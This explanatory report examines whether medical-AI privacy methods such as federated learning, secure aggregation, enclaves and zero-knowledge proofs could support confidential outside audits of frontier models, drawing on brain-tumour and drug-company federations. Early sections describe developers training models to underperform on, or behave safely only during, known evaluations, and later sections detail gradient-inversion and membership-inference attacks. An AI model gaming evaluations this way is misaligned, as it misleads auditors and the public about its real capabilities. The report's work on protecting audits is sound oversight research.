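# Can privacy-preserving methods from medical AI support outside audits of frontier models?

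## What an outside audit must keep secret, and the methods on offer

In an outside audit, a body that the developer does not control examines an AI model or the developer's claims about it. Such audits are most needed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers usually keep these models' weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more public openness cannot replace audits, since many safety-relevant facts are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

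For about a decade, hospitals and drug companies have faced the related problem of how to train and test AI models together without showing one another their data. They adopted privacy-enhancing technologies, a family of methods that let people compute on data they cannot read. Whether these methods can support an audit of a frontier model depends on what must stay secret in the audit.

In an audit for biological weapons risk, the prompts used by the evaluator, the outside body that runs the test, are secret, and so are the developer's model weights. The public wants a score it can trust that shows how often the model helps with requests it should refuse.

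Audits much like this already take place. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tests models before release and asks for versions without safety filters, to find out what a model could do if someone got past them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes one collection of prompts. It includes 149 on research that someone could misuse, which a model should answer only for vetted scientists, and 144 on harmless related biology, which a model should always answer. It also includes a group that a model should refuse to answer for anyone. SecureBio withholds some of its evaluation tasks from all outsiders. It gives developers only overall figures, so that they cannot train for particular tasks, and it forbids them to train on any part of the tests.

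### What each side hides, and why

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. On a test of weapons capabilities, a developer may also be tempted to make the model score badly, because a low score is the good result for the developer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Some prompts are also hazardous in themselves, since a well-made question about a pathogen can tell a reader what to look for.

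Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, think that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics as well as their questions. They draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed and other signs, and cut emissions only then. They note that an AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the system throughout.

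Developers most want to protect the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce and which a thief could misuse. They also guard the architecture (the layout of the model's layers), the training data and any version without safeguards. Yet an evaluator needs to know which version it is testing, often wants the version without safeguards, and for some tests wants white-box access, meaning the ability to see or use the model's internal computations as well as its outputs.

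Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. There is a privacy problem if what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator (P_M) overlaps with what the evaluator requires from the owner (R_E), so that P_M ∩ R_E is not empty. The problem is *mutual* if the evaluator's secrets (P_E) also overlap with the owner's requirements (R_M), so that P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either. Bucknall and colleagues concede that a developer may have no need to read the evaluator's prompts. But the developer does need assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds and handles the model securely, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the evaluator work. The evaluator's secrets are also at risk because a model can answer a question only if the weights and the question are brought together on some computer, and whoever runs that computer may be able to see both.

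Ordinarily, the evaluator sends prompts through an application programming interface (API) to the developer's machines, which receive them as readable text and produce the answers. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of published evaluations in which 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted samples sent through interfaces whose terms allowed reuse, which does not establish that anyone trained on them.

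Developers can promise to keep no record of an auditor's prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get such terms, or whether anyone could check that a developer keeps to them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. Two pieces by Google DeepMind staff differ in tone, if not in substance. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that contracts and no-logging rules "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that the same arrangements could fail by accident. Neither piece names a developer that trained on an auditor's confidential prompts, but the auditor would have no way of knowing if one had.

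The obvious alternatives still require one party to trust another. If the developer hands over the weights, it must trust the evaluator, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received readable frontier weights in order to protect a benchmark. A neutral third party could take both the weights and the prompts, but it would know more than either side and would itself need oversight. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) call this the recursive oversight problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

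Some question whether the evaluator should have secrets at all. ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of financial incentives, conflicts of interest and bias among companies that run hidden tests. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues propose accrediting evaluators to address the first concern and giving them deeper access to the model to address the second, though evaluators would then rediscover some of what the developer already knew. Deeper access is the more convincing answer, because accreditation shows the public that an evaluator is competent in general but not that a particular secret test is sound.

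### Seven methods

Federated learning trains one model across several institutions without moving their data. Suppose three hospitals share a model with a single weight, now at 1.0. Each trains it on its own scans, and they get 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. A central server averages these to 1.4 and sends the result back for the next round. Although the scans never leave the hospitals, the updates sent to the server can reveal training examples. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls federated learning "orchestration, not a guarantee". In federated evaluation, a simpler method, a finished model is sent to the institutions that hold test data, and only scores come back.

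Secure aggregation reveals the sum of the updates to the server, but not any individual update. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 2, 5 and 6. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. The first and second hospitals use 31, the first and third use 12, and the second and third use 50. The hospitals then send 2 + 31 + 12 = 45, 5 − 31 + 50 = 24, and 6 − 12 − 50 = −56. The random numbers cancel when the server adds these together, leaving the correct total of 13. If two hospitals collude, however, they can subtract their own updates from the total and recover the third.

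Secure multiparty computation extends the idea from sums to any calculation. Suppose two drug firms want to add their counts of adverse reactions, 9 and 4. The first splits its 9 into random shares, 64 and −55, keeps the 64 and sends the −55 to the second. The second splits its 4 into −20 and 24, keeps the 24 and sends the −20 to the first. Each firm adds the two shares it now holds, getting 44 and −31, which sum to 13. Multiplication requires the parties to exchange more messages, and a neural network consists largely of multiplications, so the traffic becomes heavy. The most efficient systems also assume semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see.

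Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that it cannot decrypt. A toy version, far too weak for real use, encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Then 2 becomes 8 and 3 becomes 27. Someone who sees only 8 and 27 can multiply them to get 216, whose remainder is 18, the encryption of 6. Modern schemes handle addition as well as multiplication, which is enough in principle for any computation. In a medical example from a UN handbook (2023), a hospital encrypts an MRI scan, a company runs its tumour detector on the encrypted scan, and only the hospital can read the answer.

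A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a colour-blind sceptic has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they differ in colour. The sceptic hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether he swapped them. A friend who was only guessing would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row, so twenty right answers convince the sceptic that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is which colour. In an audit, the proof would usually go with a commitment, a short published value that fixes a secret file so that nobody can later change the file unnoticed. The developer commits to its model's weights and then proves that a score came from those weights.

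An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer. One starts an enclave with a short public program that takes in two bank balances, prints the name of the richer person and deletes the rest. The chip issues an attestation, a signed report of which software is running, and both millionaires check it before sending their balances. The method depends on the chip's maker, which must not collude with the company that runs the machine. Outsiders tested a Gemini model under this arrangement in 2026.

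Differential privacy concerns the published result. If a hospital's count of patients with a rare disease drops from 41 to 40 in the week that a certain family moves away, the neighbours can draw their conclusion. So the hospital adds random noise and publishes 43, or 38. Formally, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any result v, the procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) = v] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = v].

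With ε = 0.1, including one person's record in the data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε protects privacy better but makes results less accurate.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

People call all these methods "private", but the word covers three different goals. The first is to keep the inputs confidential while the computation runs, the second is to make sure the right program ran on the right inputs, and the third is to limit what a reader can work out from the result. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) illustrates these goals with a letter. The envelope hides the contents from the postman, the signature and wax seal show who wrote the letter and that nobody has tampered with it, and the writer limits what the recipient can learn by leaving things out.

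A method can keep inputs secret during a computation and still let someone work them out from the result. In the example of the two drug firms, the protocol leaked nothing, but the firm that put in 9 can subtract it from the total of 13 and learn that its rival had 4. A method can also protect the data without ensuring that the result is correct. The UN handbook notes that homomorphic encryption gives the customer no way to check that the company ran the agreed computation.

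| Method | Hides the inputs | Shows that the computation was correct | Limits what the result reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | In part: raw data stay put, updates do not | No | No |
| Secure aggregation | Yes, all but the sum | No | No |
| Secure multiparty computation | Yes | Only in versions built to withstand cheating | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, from whoever computes | No | No |
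| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, from whoever checks the proof | Yes, for the statement proved | No, the statement itself is public |
| Enclave | Yes, while the hardware holds | Yes, as to which software ran | No |
| Differential privacy | No | No | Yes, for single records |

The last column matters because an audit's results can leak information to both the developer and the evaluator. A score for each prompt would show the developer where to train, which is why SecureBio releases only summaries. The evaluator may ask for the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word, and Bucknall and colleagues cite work that used such outputs to recover a hidden dimension of a model's architecture. Only differential privacy directly limits what a result reveals, but it was designed to protect one person's record among many, which is a different problem.

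### Six questions for a privacy claim

No method does everything, so saying that an audit "preserves privacy" means little without details. Kotevska and colleagues, who write about consortia of laboratories, universities, hospitals and firms, want anyone making such a claim to state six things: what is protected, from whom, through what channel it could escape, what may be disclosed, what guarantee is offered, and what evidence supports that guarantee.

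The biological weapons audit may release an overall score, but it must keep the wording of its prompts secret from the developer, including staff who later assemble training data. If the test runs through the developer's interface, the prompts could leak through the developer's own servers and logs. The guarantee against this is a contract, and the evaluator's evidence that the contract is honored is the developer's word. In an enclave, the prompts could leak through the machine's memory or whatever the software sends out. Encrypted memory and a limit on outgoing data guard against this, and the evaluator checks an attestation of these protections before uploading anything. The secrecy of the weights needs a separate claim, because they must be protected from the evaluator, and the model's answers are one way they could leak.

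An audit can leak information through channels that are easy to overlook, such as timing. Kotevska and colleagues cite federated training on a supercomputer in which each round of communication took about 33 seconds with few participants and 275 seconds as the number approached 96. An observer who timed the rounds could have learned something about who was taking part, though nobody has yet turned this into a working attack. An audit's running time could similarly hint at how many prompts it used. Kotevska and colleagues also caution against reading too much into attestation, which is evidence that certain code ran but not that the code enforced the right disclosure rule.

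The six questions from Kotevska and colleagues cover only confidentiality. An audit could answer all six perfectly even if the developer supplied a better-behaved model than the one it sells. The public also wants a score it can believe, which requires evidence that the tested model is the deployed one.

### Where medical data and frontier models part ways

Bluemke and colleagues see outside scrutiny of a frontier model as closest to federated learning among the familiar data-privacy problems, because in both cases an outsider queries something valuable that stays where it is. The comparison is sound, with the model taking the place of patient records. But a medical collaboration typically has many data holders who share one fairly small model, whereas a frontier audit involves a single holder of a very large model that it will not share.

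Several methods are poorly suited to audits because of that difference. Secure aggregation hides a participant's contribution by adding it to others, so it hides nothing when there is only one participant. Federated evaluation sends the model to the data, which the developer refuses to do. Multiparty computation generally requires all participants to know the architecture, which is secret here, and it takes more computation as the model grows. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 with seven billion weights, multiparty computation raised the time per sample from 0.05 to 12.3 seconds, while an enclave added about 1%. Trask and colleagues report that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights.

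*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) nevertheless concludes that developers can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion was premature for frontier models when the paper was written. Its example was a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and a public set of biology questions, so neither side put confidential material at risk.

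## Brain tumour models trained across hospitals

Glioblastoma is the most common malignant brain tumour in adults, but only about 3 people in 100,000 develop it, so no single hospital sees enough patients to train a reliable model. Surgeons and radiotherapists need to know where the tumour ends, but tracing its edges on MRI scans by hand takes an expert a long time. The Federated Tumor Segmentation initiative, led by the University of Pennsylvania, trains models to trace those edges while each hospital keeps its own scans. According to *OpenFL*, a paper on the software the initiative uses, the initiative's organisers want to build the largest international federation of healthcare institutions.

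### Federated averaging

The initiative uses federated averaging, the standard form of federated learning. When the server averages the hospitals' weights at the end of a round, it gives more influence to hospitals with more data. If hospital k holds n_k of the n scans in the federation, and its local training in round t + 1 ends with the weights w^k_{t+1}, the new shared model is

w_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w^k_{t+1}.

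Suppose the model has a single weight, now at 1.0. A weight of 1.4 would best fit hospital A's 300 scans, and 3.0 would best fit hospital B's 100 scans. Local training moves the weight halfway towards the hospital's own best value, so A returns 1.2 and B returns 2.0. The server weights these results by the number of scans, which gives (300/400 × 1.2) + (100/400 × 2.0) = 1.4, whereas a plain average would give 1.6. In the second round, the weight is already at A's best value, so A returns 1.4, while B returns 2.2, and the weighted average rises to 1.6. The third round gives 1.7, and later rounds approach 1.8. If the error on each scan is the squared distance between the weight and that hospital's best value, training on all 400 scans in one place would also end at 1.8.

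The server in this example never received any scans, but the updates it received from B pushed the weight up in every round, which revealed that B's patients differ from A's.

### What the tumour studies found

Real networks are more complicated than a single weight, so researchers first had to find out how much averaging reduces accuracy. Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) tested this in a simulation in *Federated learning in medicine*. They grouped public scans of 210 patients by the ten hospitals that had supplied them, with between 4 and 88 patients per hospital. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If both outlines cover 100 points and share 80 of them, the score is 160/200 = 0.8.

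The federated model scored 0.858 on the main test set and a model trained on the pooled scans scored 0.863, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 99% of pooled quality. Models trained at one hospital averaged 0.732, but the hospital with 88 patients reached 0.826 alone, so it had less to gain from collaboration than the average hospital. On a hospital's own patients, the federated model beat the local one by only 2.63% on average. The advantage was much larger on scans from a St. Louis hospital outside the group, where the federated model scored 0.771 and the local models averaged 0.666. Federated training took more computing time, needing 2.26 times as many passes through the data as pooled training.

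Sheller and colleagues also tried passing the model from one hospital to the next. Training at each hospital partly undid the training from the previous one, and accuracy rose and fell.

Two years later the initiative ran the method at real hospitals. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report data from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Not all of those sites trained the model on their own machines:

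| Role in the study | Sites | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model on their own scans | 49 | 5,493 |
| Had already published their scans, which joined as a single participant | 16 | 231 |
| Stayed out of training, to test the result | 6 | 590 |

Training started from a model built on the 231 public cases and ran for 73 rounds, with a fifth of each site's patients held back for checking. On those patients, the final model's Dice score was 33% higher than the starting model's for the tumour core, the part that surgeons target, and 16% higher for the whole tumour. (The abstract gives 23% for the whole tumour, which does not match the paper's results.) At the six outside sites, the gains were 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole tumour.

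These gains are real, but the baseline was weak, a model trained on only 231 patients. The full federation's model did not significantly improve on one from an earlier stage, which was trained on 2,471 patients at 35 sites. Pati and colleagues also let the four largest sites train separately from the same starting model and averaged the four models' outputs. This combination did not differ significantly from the full federation's model either. One likely reason is that the 35-site model already disagreed with experts no more than experts disagree with one another.

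Keeping the scans at each hospital also made mistakes harder to find. Site 48 supplied faulty outlines for some of its 46 patients, and the organisers noticed only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. The errors did little harm because the site was so small, though nobody knows how much better the model would have been without them.

### How medical federations run now

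Most federated learning in medicine still happens in simulation. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues cite a review in which only about 5% of healthcare studies involved a real deployment (*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, 2026). Their BloodCounts! consortium has installed a federated platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia.

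The platform controls who may take part in a study and for how long, which averaging does not address. An ethics approval can expire halfway through a study while the hospital's computer goes on training, which may make the whole study unlawful. Earlier federations, including the tumour initiative, relied on agreements between organisations to prevent this. The BloodCounts! server instead checks before every round that the study's approval is still valid, that the hospital's membership has not lapsed and that its role allows the requested action. The server refuses the request if any of this information is missing, and it keeps a signed log of its decisions. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 47 requests, 19 of them designed to get around the rules, and it decided all of them correctly. An audit could use these checks directly, for example to end an evaluator's access on the day its contract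 expires.

When Zhang and colleagues wrote, however, the five institutions had not yet trained a model together, because live training still needed approvals. The accuracy results come from a simulation with 54,446 blood samples from 25 English donor centres, in which models had to detect iron deficiency from a routine blood count. Models were scored on the chance that they would rank a random iron-deficient donor above a random donor without the deficiency. Federated training averaged 0.872, the same as pooled training, against 0.845 for centres working alone. Six years after the tumour simulation, approval for live training has replaced accuracy as the main obstacle.

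### What the updates give away

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might allow one participant to reconstruct private information from the other, so the project went no further. The authority has since become more favourable to the method, provided that someone assesses the risks properly.

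The changes that training makes to a model can reveal patient data. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as w × age + b. After seeing one patient, training changes w in proportion to the error times the age, and b in proportion to the error alone. For a 70-year-old and an error of 0.5, the changes are 35 and 0.5, and anyone who sees them can recover the age by dividing the first by the second. If the same update also includes a 40-year-old with an error of 0.1, the changes become 39 and 0.6, and the division gives 65, which is neither patient's age. Combining patients in one update therefore offers some protection but doesn't guarantee privacy.

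For a large network, an attacker usually has to search for the scan that produced an update. In gradient inversion, the attacker starts with random noise in place of the patient's scan, computes the update that noise would have caused, and adjusts the noise to bring that update closer to the real one. The attacker repeats this many times, looking for the x that minimises ‖g(x) − g*‖², where g* is the update the hospital sent and g(x) is the update that a guess x would cause. The most likely attacker is the server, which receives every hospital's update unless the federation hides them from it.

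Early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. In *SoK*, a review presented at USENIX Security in 2025, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that the attacker typically saw the effect of a single training step on a single batch. Hospitals normally take many steps before they send anything. Du and colleagues count an image as unrecognisable if its perceptual error is above 0.1. When they tested one standard attack on small photographs in batches of four, the error was 0.019 after one step, 0.150 after four and 0.252 after eight.

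Other ordinary features of training make the attacks harder. The attacks worked well only on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and mostly in the early rounds, before the model had learned much. Even a fairly good reconstruction could lose the private part, such as the time shown on a clock. Du and colleagues also prove that when a batch contains more numbers than the update does, some other batch would produce the same update, so even matching the update perfectly would not identify the original batch. Rounding the updates to two bits stopped the attacks in one of their tests and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. They conclude that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Valadi and colleagues write that reconstruction "appears improbable" for newer image models, even if the batch contains a single image.

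Both groups assume a server that follows the protocol and only reads the updates it receives. A malicious server can alter the model's weights before sending it out, so that individual patients leave separable traces in the updates. In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered samples from large batches this way without changing the model's architecture, a change a hospital would probably notice. They tested medical images, text and audio, and report that the attack still worked against five defences, including added noise and secure aggregation. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered exact rows from tables of data and could tell which recovered rows were correct. Their result holds only if hospitals send an update after a single step and never inspect the model they receive. *Aegis* (2026), a study of medical federations, reports that a related family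 of attacks succeeds only when the batch is no larger than the number of neurons in the layer the attacker prepared.

Hospitals could inspect the model before local training begins. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the weights at that stage, and argues that with such checks malicious servers are not a serious threat. That is too confident, because the check predates the attacks by Gong and colleagues and by Diana and colleagues. For images and an honest server, the evidence favours Du and Valadi. However, the Swedish pilot used tables of patient data, and neither group's experiments establish how safe those are.

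The tumour federation was hard to attack by these standards. Each site trained on all its training scans in every round, in blocks of 128 × 128 × 128 points, and started from a model that had already learned the task. The server also did its averaging inside an enclave, where its operator could not see it. However, the network had shortcut connections between layers, which Du and colleagues found to make inversion easier. The finished model is a separate risk, and Sheller and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to approximate training data from its weights alone. Differential privacy limits this risk, but Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, rate the resulting loss of accuracy as medium to high, which is a serious drawback for a model that guides surgery.

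### Why joint training is not an audit

Federated learning worked well in these studies, but its design is a problem for outside audits. In every round, the server sent the complete current model to each of the 49 training hospitals, and frontier developers refuse to share their models this way. Pati and colleagues list model theft among the remaining threats to federated learning, but a thief would have gained little from the tumour model because they published it at the end. They also describe their hospitals as a network of trusted sites that knew one another personally, whereas people commission outside audits because they do not want to rely on that kind of trust.

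Model size is a further obstacle. Pati and colleagues designed their training to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Storing a model with a trillion weights takes about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and training it takes more.

Federated training would not suit an audit even if the developer were willing to share its weights, because it produces a new model, whereas an audit has to assess an existing one and leave it unchanged. If evaluators trained a frontier model on their secret prompts, the model would learn the test questions. The evaluators would also send updates based on those prompts to a server. If the developer ran that server, it would be in the best position to try to recover the prompts through gradient inversion. The reassuring studies assume that the server's operator won't cheat, which an evaluator cannot take for granted here.

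One step of the procedure resembles an audit. At the start of each round, hospitals scored the incoming model on data from patients they had held out of training, and these scores revealed the faulty outlines at Site 48. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a later project devoted to testing tumour models across sites, though it also sends the model to the hospitals.

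### A grader that several evaluators could train

Joint training could still help evaluators build their own tools. An evaluator that asks a model hundreds of biology questions must decide which answers would really help someone build a weapon, and few experts can judge this. A grader, a smaller model trained on answers that experts have already marked, could do much of this work. A misuse classifier, which flags dangerous requests, would need similar data. Each evaluator has only its own prompts and marked answers, and sharing them with the others would spread hazardous material and weaken its secret tests.

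The evaluators would then take the role of the hospitals. Each would train the same openly available language model on its own marked answers and send the update to a server for averaging. All of them may hold the resulting grader. The process never uses the developer's weights, because the frontier model only supplies answers for the grader to mark.

The closest published work comes from policing. *Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that would let police agencies train a malware classifier on data they may not pool. Agencies can use some of this data domestically, but it may not influence a model that other countries receive. In an ordinary federation, they would have to leave that data out, and the classifier would recognise none of the restricted malware families. The prototype uses a second server at the border, which adds the restricted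 updates to the national model and blocks them from going further. This raised accuracy on the restricted families from 0% to 93.0%, which is 4.4 points below what the agencies would get if they ignored the legal restrictions. A government institute with classified prompts could contribute to a national grader in the same way and keep those prompts out of an international one.

A federation of evaluators would be more vulnerable than one of hospitals. Withanage and colleagues note that a single manipulated update can distort a shared model. Site 48 held 46 of more than 5,000 patients, whereas one of four equal evaluators would control a quarter of the average, so careless or dishonest marking would matter much more. Hiding the updates from the server would protect the prompts but make a bad contribution harder to trace, a conflict that Withanage and colleagues identify in police work. Small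 collections of prompts also mean few training steps, which is when gradient inversion works best, although evaluators could take more steps or mix in public examples before sending an update.

The evaluators would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous help. The tumour initiative gave every site a detailed guide to marking scans, and 96% of the sites that answered its survey called the documentation essential. The evaluators would also have to keep the finished grader away from developers, since a developer with a copy could train its model to produce answers that the grader passes.

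Training graders separately might work nearly as well as training one jointly. The four largest tumour sites each trained a model alone from a shared starting model, and together those models did about as well as the whole federation's. Four evaluators could likewise train their own graders and combine the verdicts on each answer, without exchanging model updates. But every evaluator would then have to see the answers, which may be hazardous and may reveal the questions. Joint training is therefore worth its extra risks mainly where evaluators cannot show one another the answers.

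## Rival drug companies training together under secure aggregation

Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies trained shared models in a European project called MELLODDY. According to *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), they were the first drug companies to train AI together without revealing their data. Unlike the hospitals in the tumour initiative, these companies are rivals and treat their data as trade secrets, since patents do not yet protect most of it. That makes MELLODDY the medical case closest to a group of rival AI developers.

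The data came from assays, laboratory tests that measure what a molecule does, such as whether it blocks a particular protein or harms cells. Chemists use models that predict assay results when deciding which molecules to make and test next. Better predictions could save a lot of money, because about 90% of the drug candidates that reach clinical studies fail. But the companies have measured far less than 1% of the possible combinations of molecule and assay, so each has gaps that the others' data might help fill.

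### A shared trunk and private heads

The hospitals all wanted to outline the same kind of tumour, whereas each drug company has its own assays and wants to predict their results. Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022), in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, describe how the project dealt with this by splitting the network in two. The first part, the trunk, turns a description x of a molecule into a list of useful features,

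h = σ(W₀x),

where W₀ holds the trunk's weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The second part, the head, turns these features into predictions for the assays of company n:

ŷₙ = Wₙh.

All ten companies trained a common trunk, W₀, together. Each company also trained its own head, Wₙ, which it did not share. After training, each company attached its head to the trunk, which gave it a model that no rival had.

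The companies also removed whatever the training did not need. Before uploading data to the platform, they replaced each chemical structure with a fingerprint, a list of numbers that describes the molecule's structure. They replaced each assay's name with a column number, and only the assay's owner knew what the number stood for.

Private heads could also let evaluators train a joint grader even if they disagree about what counts as dangerous help. The evaluators could share a trunk while each head applies its owner's definition. They would still need a common data format. To get one, MELLODDY's companies followed a joint manual and ran the same preparation software.

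### What the companies gained

*MELLODDY* (2022), the paper on the project's results, reports a dataset of more than 2.6 billion measurements on over 21 million molecules. Most of the measurements were auxiliary data from cruder, large-scale screening. Oldenhof and colleagues count only about 100 million from the assays that the companies mainly wanted to predict.

Every company's models improved slightly. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the shared models typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one when classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% when estimating how active they were. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the companies' own classification scores at 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A company that scored 0.70 alone would therefore have reached about 0.712.

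The shared models could also make confident predictions about a wider range of molecules. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical increase of 10%, while the review reports a median of 12%. Improvements were markedly larger for assays of drug safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. More data kept helping, but with diminishing returns.

The benefits were also uneven. Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, told Amsen that companies with a lot of data got little in return, whereas "if you put a little bit of data in, you got more out". Secure aggregation makes this hard to correct with payments, because it hides what each company contributed. The textbook solution, the Shapley value, averages how much a company adds to every possible group of the others. With ten companies, this would require training a separate model for each of more than a thousand groups.

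In the third year, the companies spent $1.189 million on computing for 219 training and evaluation plans, or about $5,400 per plan, which a large drug company can afford. One pass through the data took between 1.7 and 12.9 hours, and a model typically needed about 20 passes. Drug companies are still pursuing federated training. Eli Lilly now runs a federated platform called TuneLab, which had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants by April 2026, and five companies are piloting another for antibodies and similar drugs. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who took part in MELLODDY, is less convinced and suggested to Amsen that companies might do better to produce new data together and publish them.

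### Why the companies hid their updates

Even without names or structures, an update to the trunk could reveal a company's plans. In a membership inference attack, an attacker with a particular molecule in mind tests whether it was in the training data. This is easier than gradient inversion, because the attacker needs only a yes-or-no answer. Oldenhof and colleagues report that such attacks were more than 90% accurate on a single company's update. A rival could use them to learn that a company was working on a certain compound, and from that guess its business strategy.

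Differential privacy would have limited the leak, but the companies found the loss of accuracy unacceptable. Their gains were only 2% to 4%, so they had little accuracy to lose. Instead, they chose secure aggregation, which doesn't add lasting noise to the model.

### The protocol, step by step

MELLODDY adapted a protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for mobile phones that jointly train a model to predict the next word in a text message. Phones often lose their connection, so much of the protocol deals with participants who drop out partway through.

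The same protocol could add up counts of AI incidents. Suppose developers A, B and C had 4, 9 and 2 serious incidents last year and want to reveal only the total. As in the hospital example in the introduction, each pair shares a random number, or mask, that cancels in the total. The masks are 37 for A and B, 58 for A and C, and 21 for B and C. This time, the developers work modulo 100, adding or subtracting 100 until the result lies between 0 and 99.

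A sends 4 + 37 + 58 = 99. B gets 9 − 37 + 21 = −7 and sends 93, which is −7 modulo 100. C gets 2 − 58 − 21 = −77 and likewise sends 23. The server adds 99, 93 and 23 to get 215, which is 15 modulo 100, the correct total of 4 + 9 + 2.

Working modulo 100 helps keep the counts secret. With ordinary addition, the server could guess from an unusually large masked number that the count was large. Modulo 100, all results from 0 to 99 are equally likely whatever the true count is, so the server learns nothing about A's count from the 99. The developers must choose a modulus larger than any total they expect, since a total of 115 would also come out as 15.

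A model update contains far more numbers than an incident report, so exchanging a separate mask for each number between every pair would take too much traffic. Instead, each pair uses a standard key exchange to agree on a short secret seed, from which both sides generate the same long list of random-looking masks. The key exchange lets two parties derive a shared secret from public messages without revealing it to anyone who reads them.

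Suppose that C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before sending its number. The server has 99 + 93 = 192, or 92 modulo 100, although A and B had only 13 incidents between them. The surplus of 79 comes from the two masks that C's number would have cancelled, 58 and 21. A and B could correct the total by telling the server those masks. But if C was only slow, its 23 may then arrive, and the server can add 79 to get 102, or 2 modulo 100, which is C's secret count. A dishonest server could obtain the masks on purpose by falsely announcing that C had dropped out.

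To prevent this, each participant also adds a self-mask, a random number that it shares with nobody in readable form:

| Developer | Count | Pairwise masks | Number with pairwise masks | Self-mask | Number actually sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +37, +58 | 99 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 9 | −37, +21 | 93 | 30 | 23 |
| C | 2 | −58, −21 | 23 | 45 | 68 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 85 | 0 |

If C's 68 arrives late, the server can remove the pairwise masks but gets only 47, which is C's count plus a self-mask that the server does not have. If all three numbers arrive on time, they sum to 0 modulo 100. The server then obtains the self-masks, which total 85, and subtracts them to get −85, or 15 modulo 100.

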